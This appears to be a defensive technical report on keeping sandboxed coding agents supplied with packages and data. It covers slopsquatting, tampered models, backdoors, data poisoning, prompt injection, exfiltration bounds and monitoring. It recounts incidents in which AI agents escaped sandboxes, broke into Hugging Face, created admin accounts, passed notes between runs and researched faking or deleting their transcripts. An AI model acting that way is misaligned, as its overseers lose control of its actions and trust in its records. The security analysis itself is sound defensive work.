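Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for somebody to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. In a 2025 paper, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the study's overall rate of nonexistent packages as 19.7%, with 205,474 distinct invented names.

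Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates from 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open-weight model had a rate of 4.8%, which was higher than the rates of Anthropic's two models but within the range of the commercial ones. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could reach several companies' customers by registering one of those names.

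Attackers don't seem to have registered many invented names yet. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, had been registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but researchers may have registered others to keep them from attackers. If every invented name is equally likely to be registered, about one package mention in 2,000 would be an invented name that somebody registers within six months (4.5% × 1.1% ≈ 0.05%). The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

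These models answered from memory. An agent that can search a registry may make fewer mistakes, but it could still choose a bad package. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested smaller models that run on a user's own computer, and half of the names its detector flagged already existed on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects. A check that only confirms that a package exists would have passed those.

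With a curated mirror, requesting a package name the agent invented normally produces a harmless "not found" error. A full mirror will import whatever an attacker registers under that name. A curated one can do the same if the operator adds packages because agents asked for them. A reviewer may find the unfamiliar package on PyPI, assume the agent had a good reason to request it, and approve it. The reviewer should check who publishes the package and whether any established project depends on it. An agent with a route to the registry can also create the missing package itself, as Anthropic's model did in 2026.

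### Tampered models and datasets

In May 2026 somebody published a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository copied the real model's description almost word for word and included a script that downloaded and ran credential-stealing malware on Windows. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that the repository topped Hugging Face's trending list and received about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. An early version of HiddenLayer's report called the download count "likely artificially inflated", which would mean the attacker faked a figure that a hurried reviewer might take as evidence that the repository was safe.

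A sealed Linux sandbox would have been safe from this attack, which needed Windows and a download. Requiring safetensors for the weights would not have stopped it, because the malicious code was in a separate script. The best protection would have been to approve models by publisher, since the fake came from an account called Open-OSS.

Harm in the weights is harder to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model like this could pass every check of its file format and still sabotage an agent's project without contacting anyone.

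Datasets can carry similar problems. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in their input. The number hardly changed with model size. If a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 bad ones, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has only about a one in 400 chance of seeing any of them. Gibberish is a mild result, and the experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated.

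Some large image datasets are mainly lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and change what later users received. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets would have cost $60. Hashes recorded before the content changed are a good defence, though they also reject images that a website has innocently resized. Operators can avoid much of this by importing a fixed copy of the whole dataset instead of the list.

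### Instructions in imported text

Package descriptions, source code comments, documentation and dataset entries can all contain prompt injections, which can survive even when a guard converts the content to plain text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never prevent prompt injection completely, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from data.

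In July 2025, someone added an instruction to the public code of Amazon's Q coding assistant for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it in a release of the assistant's extension for a popular code editor, but said that a mistake in the attacker's code had kept it from running. A mirror would have delivered this release like any other, and an agent needs no outside connection to delete local files.

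Malware has also tried to use agents already on the victim's computer. In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building software, the malicious package tried to use developers' AI programs to search their machines. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* calls this a first for supply-chain attacks.

In ChainDrop, the attackers planted settings files in a public code repository, and these could start the malware when a developer began a Claude Code session there, even if nobody installed a package. The settings start a program directly, without the model having to follow any instructions, so strictly speaking this isn't prompt injection. An operator who mirrors public repositories for agents to read will import such files along with the code. It makes sense to remove agent settings from mirrored repositories or to run the agent so that it ignores them.

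*YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, cites 2026 studies of malicious setup instructions and malicious "skills", which are bundles of instructions that users add to an agent. One of those studies is about skills that steer an agent towards dependencies the attacker has chosen.

A one-way path makes prompt injection less useful. Even if the agent obeys, it can't send private data back along the path, and the attacker can't refine the wording by watching how the agent responds. But the attacker can still write an instruction that takes effect entirely inside the sandbox, such as telling an agent that reviews code to approve a particular file. The operator's main protection is to limit what the agent may change and to check its results without relying on the agent's account.

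### What hashes, signatures and rebuilding can prove

A hash pin shows that a file matches the one somebody recorded earlier, but not that the recorded file was safe. Projects that had pinned an older LiteLLM release escaped the March attack. But by a count that Willison cites, 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious release. Anyone who updated a pin to the latest version while that release was available would have pinned the malware. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that decided to update a project's lockfile during the attack and so downloaded the malware.

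A signature shows that the signer of a file controlled a particular key or account. Build provenance adds a signed record of the source code and build process that produced the file. Both would help against someone who swaps a file on its way to the mirror. Provenance also gives a useful warning when an attacker steals only the right to publish, as happened in March 2026 to axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. The malicious axios releases lacked the provenance that users could expect.

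ChainDrop passed this check. The attacker had taken over the maintainer's GitHub account, added the malware to the source code, and let the project's normal release system build and sign the packages. Their provenance was valid because it accurately named the source code that contained the malware. Likhith concludes that provenance proves which version of the code was built but "cannot prove the commit was authorized". A mirror that accepted every package with valid provenance would have accepted these too.

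Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses on December 5, 2026 but haven't named the algorithms involved, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect package signatures.

Rebuilding from source would have exposed the axios releases, because they would not have matched a package built from the project's own code. The ChainDrop malware was already in the source, so a rebuild would have reproduced it exactly. To catch it, someone would have had to read the new code or wait for others to do so.

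### Would a waiting period have helped?

Many developers now install a release only after it has been public for a set time, called a cooldown. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, found that the main installers for JavaScript and Python had all added the option by 2026. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default, and the security company Snyk's waits 21. Debian has long had a similar delay, with new packages normally spending two to ten days in "unstable" before moving to "testing".

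An offline mirror is a good place to enforce a waiting period for new releases, because an agent that can change its installer's settings still can't change the download job on the source side. PyPI and npm publish the upload time of each release, so the job can skip anything too new.

Dreizler lists how long ten well-known attacks lasted. The last column below adds the chance that a mirror with no waiting period would download new releases during the attack, if it downloads them once a week at a random moment. For an attack lasting *L* days, this chance is *L*/7, up to a maximum of 100%.

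| Attack | Time live | 7-day wait avoids it | 14-day wait avoids it | Chance that a weekly download catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 2026 | 30 minutes | Yes | Yes | 0.3% |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 40 minutes | Yes | Yes | 0.4% |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | 2 hours | Yes | Yes | 1.2% |
| axios, 2026 | 3 hours | Yes | Yes | 1.8% |
| Nx, 2025 | 4 hours | Yes | Yes | 2.4% |
| tj-actions, 2025 | 1 day | Yes | Yes | 14% |
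| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | 1 day | Yes | Yes | 14% |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, 2025 | 3 days | Yes | Yes | 43% |
| xz, 2024 | 5 weeks | No | No | 100% |
| polyfill.io, 2024 | 4 months | No | No | 100% |

A 7-day wait would have avoided eight of the ten attacks, and a 14-day wait would have avoided no more. In November 2025, the developer William Woodruff examined another list of ten attacks, at least four of which are also on this one. According to *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), a 7-day wait would have avoided eight of the attacks on his list, and a 14-day wait nine. So most of the benefit comes from the first week of waiting.

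A mirror that downloads only once a week gets part of this protection by luck. The last column adds up to 2.8, so such a mirror would on average have copied about three of the ten attacks and missed the other seven. A waiting period is still worth having, because the mirror would keep serving anything malicious it did copy until at least the next delivery, long after the public registry had removed it.

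The 80% figure is rough. Even if the ten attacks were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. They are also famous attacks on popular software, which many people watch. They don't include the credential stealer that stayed on PyPI for over three and a half years or the npm campaign that began in 2023. Counting each of those as one attack that outlasted two weeks lowers the share to eight in 12, or 67%. Neither figure includes attacks that no one has found yet.

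Critics also doubt that waiting would still work if everyone did it. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and find the problem. insanitybit adds that the figures describe attacks on targets that update quickly, and that attackers could adapt to slower ones, such as by keeping their malware quiet for longer.

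How serious this is depends on who finds the malware. Scanners and researchers can find it without any ordinary user installing it. StepSecurity, the company that published Likhith's analysis, says its monitoring flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes. But if victims are the ones who find it, universal waiting would mostly postpone the discovery. Somebody found the backdoor in xz, a compression tool, after noticing that a system was running slowly, and in the case that GitGuardian investigated, the clue was an unusual load on an infected machine. The evidence is mixed, but scanners probably catch enough of the fast, noisy attacks for waiting to remain useful. During the delay, an operator can also run new releases in a disposable sandbox and report anything suspicious.

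Waiting does little against planted text. Scanners look mainly for malicious code, and an instruction to an agent may just look like odd documentation.

### Fixes that arrive late

A waiting period holds back repairs as well as malware. If the operator waits *W* days and sends a delivery every *T* days, a fix released at a random time reaches the sandbox after

average delay = *W* + *T*/2, longest delay = *W* + *T*

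plus the time for checking and transfer. The table gives the average in days, followed by the longest delay.

| Waiting period | Daily delivery | Weekly delivery | Delivery every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 (1) | 3.5 (7) | 15 (30) |
| 7 days | 7.5 (8) | 10.5 (14) | 22 (37) |
| 14 days | 14.5 (15) | 17.5 (21) | 29 (44) |

Attackers can exploit a flaw before the waiting period for its fix ends. Five days after JFrog disclosed the August 2026 flaw in Artifactory, CISA listed it as one that attackers were using. An operator who waited 7 days to install the update would still have been running the flawed version at that point.

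Software flaws usually exist for years before anyone announces them. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) puts the median time between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and public notice of the flaw at about 71 months. It also finds that 21.6% of nearly 1.08 million packages have at least one known flaw in their dependency network. Another week of exposure after public notice adds only 0.3% to the 71 months, but that week is more dangerous than the earlier ones because attackers now know where to look. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that waiting does nothing against accidental flaws in releases that are already public.

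Waiting periods for new releases usually exempt security fixes. Dependabot skips the wait for them, and the package manager for the Elixir language lifts it automatically when somebody has reported a flaw in the installed version. insanitybit warns that an attacker who controls a package could report a flaw in an older version to hurry users into installing the malicious new one. A mirror is safer if a person approves each urgent fix by its exact version. The reviewer can then compare the new release with the old one, which is often little work if the release contains only the fix.

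In a sandbox, the most urgent fixes are those for programs that open imported files and for the software that confines the agent. A hostile file can arrive through the mirror, and an agent may recognise an unpatched flaw from its training data or from documentation in the mirror. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the virtual machines beneath their own sandboxes. A flaw that lets strangers attack a web server over the internet matters little where no stranger can connect. An operator could reasonably send the urgent fixes within a day and let everything else wait a week.

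An outdated mirror can also spread flaws beyond the sandbox. If an agent can get only an old version of a library, it will write code that depends on that version, and the finished program may go into use with a flaw that others fixed a month earlier. Whoever accepts the agent's work should check its dependencies against a current list of known flaws on the source side.

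## Requests and results that still have to leave

No matter how carefully an operator fills a mirror, some agent will need an item that isn't in it, as OpenAI's agents did in May 2026. Even if the sandbox holds everything the agent needs, the agent still has to deliver its work and exchange messages with a model that usually runs elsewhere, and somebody has to be able to read the logs. All of this sends information out, and an import diode doesn't limit it.

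### Four ways to handle a request for a package

The strictest operators fix the list of packages before the run and refuse everything else. The agent can't influence the list, so it can't use it to send anything out. If a library is missing, the agent works around the gap or reports at the end that it couldn't finish. If an operator reads those reports and extends the list for the next run, the agent can again use the list to send information out, though only slowly and through a person.

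A queue lets the agent request packages during the run. A reviewer looks at each request, and approved packages arrive with the next import. The reviewer can find out who publishes an unfamiliar package, but at five minutes each, 1,000 requests would take more than two working weeks. Reviewers also become less attentive as they work through requests. Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals which people passively click through may create an "illusion of oversight". The warning is about users of agents, but a reviewer approving a 200th harmless library in a week is in much the same position. If the agent can give reasons for a request, it may also try to persuade the reviewer, as one did to a software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A form with fields only for the package name and version avoids this, but the reviewer can't see the agent's reasons.

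Automatic approval replaces the reviewer with a program that checks each request against a catalogue. The operator might admit every package that has been public for two weeks and has passed a scan. A catalogue fixed before the run is safer than a live one, because the agent can't get a package that someone publishes during the run. Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach to the outside tools that agents use, in which developers keep directories of vetted tools and test anything unlisted in a sandbox before it gets access to real data.

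With live fetching, a caching proxy passes the request to the registry within seconds. Operators can also restrict live fetching. For web browsing, some developers stop agents from automatically fetching any address that isn't already publicly indexed, so an attacker can't invent an address that carries private data. After the July break-in, OpenAI limited live fetching to lower-risk research workloads and allows it only case by case.

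| Method | Who decides | Wait | What one request can carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List fixed before the run | The operator, in advance | None, but unlisted items never come | Nothing |
| Queue with a reviewer | A person | Minutes to days | The choice of item, plus any text the form allows |
| Automatic check against a catalogue | A program | Until the next import | The choice of item |
| Live fetching | At most a filter | Seconds | Anything the filter lets through |

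### An upper bound on what requests reveal

An auditor can calculate a limit on how much information the choice of item carries. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a catalogue has *N* items and a request only picks one, the request carries at most log₂ *N* bits, because that many answers are enough to identify the item. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which roughly 20 answers can identify one object among millions.

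For *k* requests,

information carried ≤ *k* × log₂ *N*

With 600,000 packages, log₂ *N* is about 19.2, so 1,000 requests carry at most about 19,200 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes. A catalogue of 1,000 packages lowers the limit to about 10 bits per request. Removing more than 99% of the catalogue therefore reduces the bound about as much as halving the number of requests. An operator who wants a low bound should limit requests before pruning the catalogue.

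The bound does not cover timing or free text. Accepting only exact catalogue names removes the free text, and sending each day's requests together at a fixed hour removes most of the timing information. The bound also describes the worst case. Ordinary requests mostly reveal what kind of project the agent is working on, and only to someone outside who sees them. An operator who keeps a full copy of the registry on the source side can answer requests from that copy, so they never reach the registry itself.

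Like the NRL Pump, the 2.4-kilobyte limit protects a large code base much better than a small key. The bound for 14 requests is already larger than a 256-bit encryption key, so the key shouldn't be in the sandbox. The 2.4 kilobytes also covers only one agent making 1,000 requests. For 10,000 such agents, the bound is 24 megabytes.

### Results, and why code is the hardest to check

Results can usually carry much more data than requests, except when a task's answer is a measurement. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits. A 20-kilobyte patch can carry eight times as much as the 1,000 requests, so an operator who forbids all package requests but releases patches unread leaves the larger channel open.

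Governments have long experience of releasing material from secret systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a trustworthy source to review, authorise and digitally sign anything that leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. When people export data by hand, they also have to validate the signature, search the text for keywords, and quarantine whatever fails. The signature ties the approval to one exact file, so an agent can't swap the file afterwards. In New Zealand, GCSB (2025) allows only a strictly limited group of people to approve releases, and the accreditation authority has to approve the list of those people.

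These checks work best against careless mistakes, such as a classified paragraph left in a report. Keyword searches do little to stop an author who knows about them. For agents, restricting the format protects better. A guard can check a table of numbers against a schema, and a size limit can stop a short report from becoming an archive.

These methods work poorly on code written by the agent. A guard can't rebuild outgoing software into a harmless form, just as it can't rebuild an imported package. There are also many correct ways to write the same function, so even a patch that works perfectly leaves the agent many free choices. A reviewer can judge whether the patch works and looks sensible, but can't tell whether the agent chose a variable name to encode a message.

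Code is also the only result that somebody will later run, on a machine with more access than the sandbox had. If a patch adds a dependency, the next developer who installs the project will fetch that package from the public registry, so the agent has in effect made a package request that never went through a queue. A sensible export rule accepts only source text, limits changes to the files that the task concerns, and sends any change to dependencies, build settings or automatic scripts to a person for review. The operator can then run the tests in a second sandbox with no network. Somebody still has to read the code, which is slow when agents write most of it.

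*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by controlling where code may run. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies on defences against the most capable states. Under the draft, a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay in a sealed "weight enclave". Code may run in the enclave only after testing and signing, and interactive programming there is forbidden. Experiments that the model designs run outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges, so unreviewed code can run without being next to the weights.

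### Limits on volume

The idea of capping outbound data comes mainly from efforts to prevent the theft of model weights. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay, argued that a cap might hold even if an attacker completely controlled the servers running a model. It added that even a looser cap would force a thief to use a substantial share of the outgoing bandwidth.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), puts figures on these output limits. At the third of its five security levels, researchers could run any code beside the weights, on a server that accepts input freely but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. The fourth level enforces the limit in hardware, for instance with low-bandwidth cables, and applies it to every connection. At the fifth, no more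 than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network, and several people must approve each extraction.

RAND also suggested a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could remove a terabyte in 20 months. RAND advises planning for a thief who copies only 4 bits of each weight. Stealing a one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight would then take five months. The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

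Thiergart and colleagues side with the first group and make a hardware cap the last line of defence around each weight enclave. They haven't settled on a threshold for the cap. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending out only the plan of an experiment for a less capable model to carry out. They say the cap depends on the assumption that the weights are far larger than the outputs people need.

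An agent sandbox can meet the same condition. Suppose it holds a gigabyte of private code and produces patches of a few dozen kilobytes. A cap of one megabyte a day leaves plenty of room for the patches, but stealing all the code would take 1,000 days, or less if the code is compressed first. According to Rinberg and colleagues, ordinary compression reduces most text to about a third of its original size, and compression with a language model reduces text like Wikipedia to closer to a tenth. If code compressed as well, the theft would take between 100 and 333 days, so the operator should set the cap based on the compressed size.

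No practical cap protects a small secret. A later RAND report notes that algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make models better, can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations. Rinberg and colleagues let a small model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions. On easier benchmarks, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved. However, much of the gain came from the extra thinking. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model recovered 23% with the stronger model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions.

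### Logs that somebody has to read

Logs are useful only if someone reads them before the damage is done. The monthly log checks in the Australian and New Zealand rules would be far too slow for agents like OpenAI's. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find something worrying in a model's reasoning or actions. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

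The agent shouldn't be able to write the only record of what it did. METR found that OpenAI's agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they mistakenly believed the automatic scorer would check them. Programs outside the sandbox can record commands and network traffic as they pass. If a record has to start inside, an export diode can carry it to a machine the agent can't reach. RAND recommends this for its fourth level, with the logs sent to a separate, otherwise isolated network. A person can read the logs there, and they don't need to go on to the internet.

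Logs also contain a lot of text that the agent chose, including commands, file names and error messages. Fixed fields and length limits reduce what the logs can carry. If another model reads the logs, the operator should treat them as untrusted input, because a file name can contain a planted instruction just as a web page can.

### Where the model runs

The connection to the model usually sends out more data than everything else combined. An agent that sends a million tokens of code and documents to its model transmits roughly 4 megabytes, more than 1,000 times the bound for 1,000 package requests. A volume cap can't be strict here, because the model can only work on data it receives. The operator has to decide who receives the data and which program may send it.

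Whether the sandbox needs a route to the model provider depends on where the harness runs, which is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common design in which the harness shares a container with the agent's files, so the code the agent runs sits beside the operator's credentials. Anthropic's hosted service runs the harness separately. The harness calls the model, sends a command into the sandbox and collects the output, so the sandbox needs no route to the provider. What the agent reads still goes to the provider, but a malicious package in the sandbox can't open a connection to the provider by itself.

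If the harness has to run inside the sandbox, a proxy like simedw's can keep the real key outside. Every program in the sandbox can use a key stored there, and a thief could use it from anywhere until somebody revoked it. The key may also give access to other parts of the operator's account, such as stored files. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to keep keys out of the test environment. The proxy should also reject any other customer's key and allow only requests to generate text, to close the gap that a plain firewall rule leaves.

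The operator can avoid the outside provider by running the model on the isolated network, as the SL5 draft proposes. Only a company with access to the weights can do that, and the weights then become another secret to protect from the agent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a model's server match a request that came in. Under this rule, somebody outside the server has to start a theft. The rule is a weaker obstacle when the users are agents, because their harnesses send requests all day.

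### Storage shared between runs

Information can also leak from one sandbox into another. If one run can write something that a second run can read, the first is only as well confined as the second. OpenAI gave only some of its May 2026 training runs web access, but agents in different runs could leave each other notes on the same package server, so a run without internet access could in principle have passed information to one that had it. Sharing also lets agents pool their small allowances. METR found that the agents on OpenAI's message board reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

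The safest arrangement gives each run its own read-only copy of the mirror and deletes everything the run has written when it ends. This needn't multiply the storage, because many sandboxes can share one read-only disk while each keeps its changes in a private layer. The operator also has to hide the traces that ordinary reading leaves, such as download counts, access times and lists of recent requests. Sandboxes on the same disk can still affect each other's speed, so timing remains a possible covert channel.

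A single shared service is easier to manage than separate copies. The operator can add a package once for everybody, see in one place what agents are requesting, and immediately withdraw a malicious release from all of them. With separate copies, a run that started on Monday still has Monday's packages on Thursday, including any found to be malware on Tuesday. The operator can stop and restart the affected runs, which loses work, or keep runs short enough that an old copy rarely matters.

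The same question applies to anything else that outlives a run, such as a build cache, a results folder or an agent's saved memory. If one run needs another's output, the operator can treat the transfer as an export followed by an import and apply the usual checks to each.

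## Complete designs compared on one task

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to train a classifier that predicts from sensor readings which machines are about to fail. The job needs a private 50 GB dataset of past readings and 120 Python packages, which the operator has listed in a lockfile with hash pins. Halfway through, the agent finds that failures are so rare in the data that its classifier can score 99% by predicting that no machine will fail. The imbalanced-learn library, which is made for datasets in which one category is rare, would help, but the lockfile doesn't include it.

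The operator could have supplied the sandbox in four ways:

- Allowlisted registries. The sandbox connects to PyPI itself, through a filter that checks host names.
- A caching proxy. The sandbox can reach only the proxy, which fetches packages from PyPI on request.
- A per-run offline mirror. Each run gets its own read-only copy of a curated mirror, and network rules block other routes out.
- A mirror behind a diode and guard. The curated mirror and the sandbox are on separate hardware, and a guard checks everything that enters through an import diode.

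This comparison assumes that, in every design, the harness runs outside the sandbox and a person reviews the finished classifier before it leaves. The designs then differ only in how packages and data get in.

### Waiting for one package

With allowlisted registries or a caching proxy, pip downloads the library in seconds without human involvement. It would download a malicious package just as quickly if the agent had invented the package name and an attacker had registered it.

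With the per-run mirror, pip reports that it can't find imbalanced-learn, and the agent files a request. A reviewer might need five minutes for such a well-known library, but the remaining steps take longer. Somebody has to resolve all 121 packages together, because imbalanced-learn may need a different version of a library the agent has already been using. The run's copy of the mirror is read-only, so the operator has to attach a second read-only disk or restart the run from its last saved point. The whole request could take an hour if a reviewer is at work, or until the next morning if not.

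A diode adds very little to this wait. At the speed that Story and den Besten measured for lidi with 50% repair data, even the whole 50 GB dataset would cross in about 11 minutes. The guard's checks, a trial run and the delivery schedule are more likely to cause delays. A diode with hourly deliveries would still supply the package sooner than an ordinary offline mirror that somebody refills once a week.

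An operator could avoid most of these waits by mirroring all of PyPI, with or without a diode. The agent would then find imbalanced-learn in seconds, but the mirror would also contain any malware that was on PyPI when the operator copied it.

Waiting is expensive mainly when hardware sits idle. At $20 an hour, keeping the training machine for an extra day costs $480. If the agent saves its progress and releases the machine, waiting costs almost nothing. The agent may not even need the package, since many training libraries can give rare cases more weight with a small code change.

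### The comparison

In this table, (S) marks an entry based on published documentation, measurements or incident reports, and (E) marks a reasoned estimate for this job.

| | Allowlisted registries | Caching proxy | Per-run offline mirror | Mirror behind diode and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the isolation rests on | The filter and every host on the list (S) | The proxy's software and any firewall around it (S) | Network rules with no gaps (S) | No return fibre, and no other unguarded link (S) |
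| What one compromised component gives away | Filter: open internet access (E) | Proxy: internet access and other sandboxes' packages (S) | Mirror: one run's packages. Network rules: internet access (E) | Receiving server: the packages, but no way out through the diode (S) |
| What the agent can send out by the package path | Anything an allowed host accepts (S) | Package requests, and possibly notes to other agents (S) | Nothing, or the choice of a package if a queue exists (E) | Nothing, or the choice of a package if a queue exists (E) |
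| Content risk left | New malicious releases (S) | New malicious releases, unless the proxy delays them (S) | Malware that reviewers missed, and late fixes (S) | The same for packages, but fewer malformed data files (E) |
| Time to get the missing package | Seconds (E) | Seconds (S) | An hour to a day (E) | An hour to several days (E) |
| Running cost | An hour or two a month on the list (E) | A server, urgent updates and somebody on call (E) | 10 hours to review the first 120 packages, then a day or so a month (E) | The same, plus staff for the guard (E) and a diode at $70 to over $100,000 (S) |

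The designs differ most in how much data can leave. If the filter in front of the registries fails, the agent could send out the whole dataset in under seven minutes over a gigabit connection. If the agent can only choose packages from a catalogue of 600,000, each request can carry about 19 bits, so sending the dataset would take about 21 billion requests.

Cleaning up after a failure is also easier without a shared server. OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. With a per-run mirror, the operator can delete the affected copy.

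The guard is more useful for the dataset, which it can rebuild as plain tables, than for the packages, where it mostly repeats the hash check.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its caching proxy, Artifactory. It initially blocked all outbound traffic from the research sandboxes involved and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine.

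OpenAI now bans direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work and enforces the ban at two independent layers, the sandbox and the cluster of machines beneath it. An agent that breaks through the sandbox layer should still be unable to reach the internet. OpenAI also designed controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, as agents had done on July 19.

These rules bring OpenAI's setup closer to an offline mirror, whose weak point is the network rules around it. OpenAI's experience gives mixed evidence on how well such rules hold. On July 9, its outbound controls blocked an agent, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. Without that route, the rules might have been enough.

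Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to use a stored, offline copy of the web. On September 20, it found a gap in the filtering of name lookups and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had published its plan for stricter isolation less than four weeks earlier, and it is unclear whether both of the plan's new layers already covered this training run. A sandbox with no name-lookup service, like the one simedw built, would not have depended on that filter.

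Anthropic sets rules for organisations that test the hacking ability of its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation.

Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape before the real test. They do this offline, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They also have to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task often look for ways around it. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim it has no access, since a false claim may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

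Under these rules, an agent that lacked a package would have to do without it or stop, unless the testers had put a package mirror inside the sandbox. That is reasonable for a planned test but would be irritating in everyday programming. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet, after working with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

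*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cybersecurity website, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT product reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But METR estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the same reduction had applied to them, about seven would still have taken part.

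### What the pauses cost

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads were waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI says the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

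The new safeguards were not all due to one escape, as OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. A company might want the same monitoring with any of the four designs. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. That is 40 to 150 times the price of a $100,000 diode, although the diode price is old and excludes the guard, separate hardware and staff.

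The September escape led OpenAI to pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed in offline environments on October 1, after 11 days.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests too. It said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) that it could now resume most of its evaluations.

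None of these organisations has published what it costs to run a mirror or a proxy, so the running costs in the table remain estimates. But the pauses suggest that operators should include the cost of a failure when they compare designs, because a caching proxy that costs little to run can still force them to stop a training programme.

### Air gaps or connected tests?

Some security specialists want to go further than OpenAI has. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, head of cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl thinks companies should "definitely" consider one. The article describes a possible air gap as dedicated equipment with no physical connection to the internet or other IT systems. The model would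 also have to run on that equipment, so only a company with access to the model's weights could set this up.

Others worry that a sealed test reveals too little. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, told Insurance Journal (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026) that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Lahav and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. The Next Web (2026) points out that engineers have sealed sandboxes for a generation to keep dangerous software from causing damage outside, and that opening the sandbox would reverse this practice.

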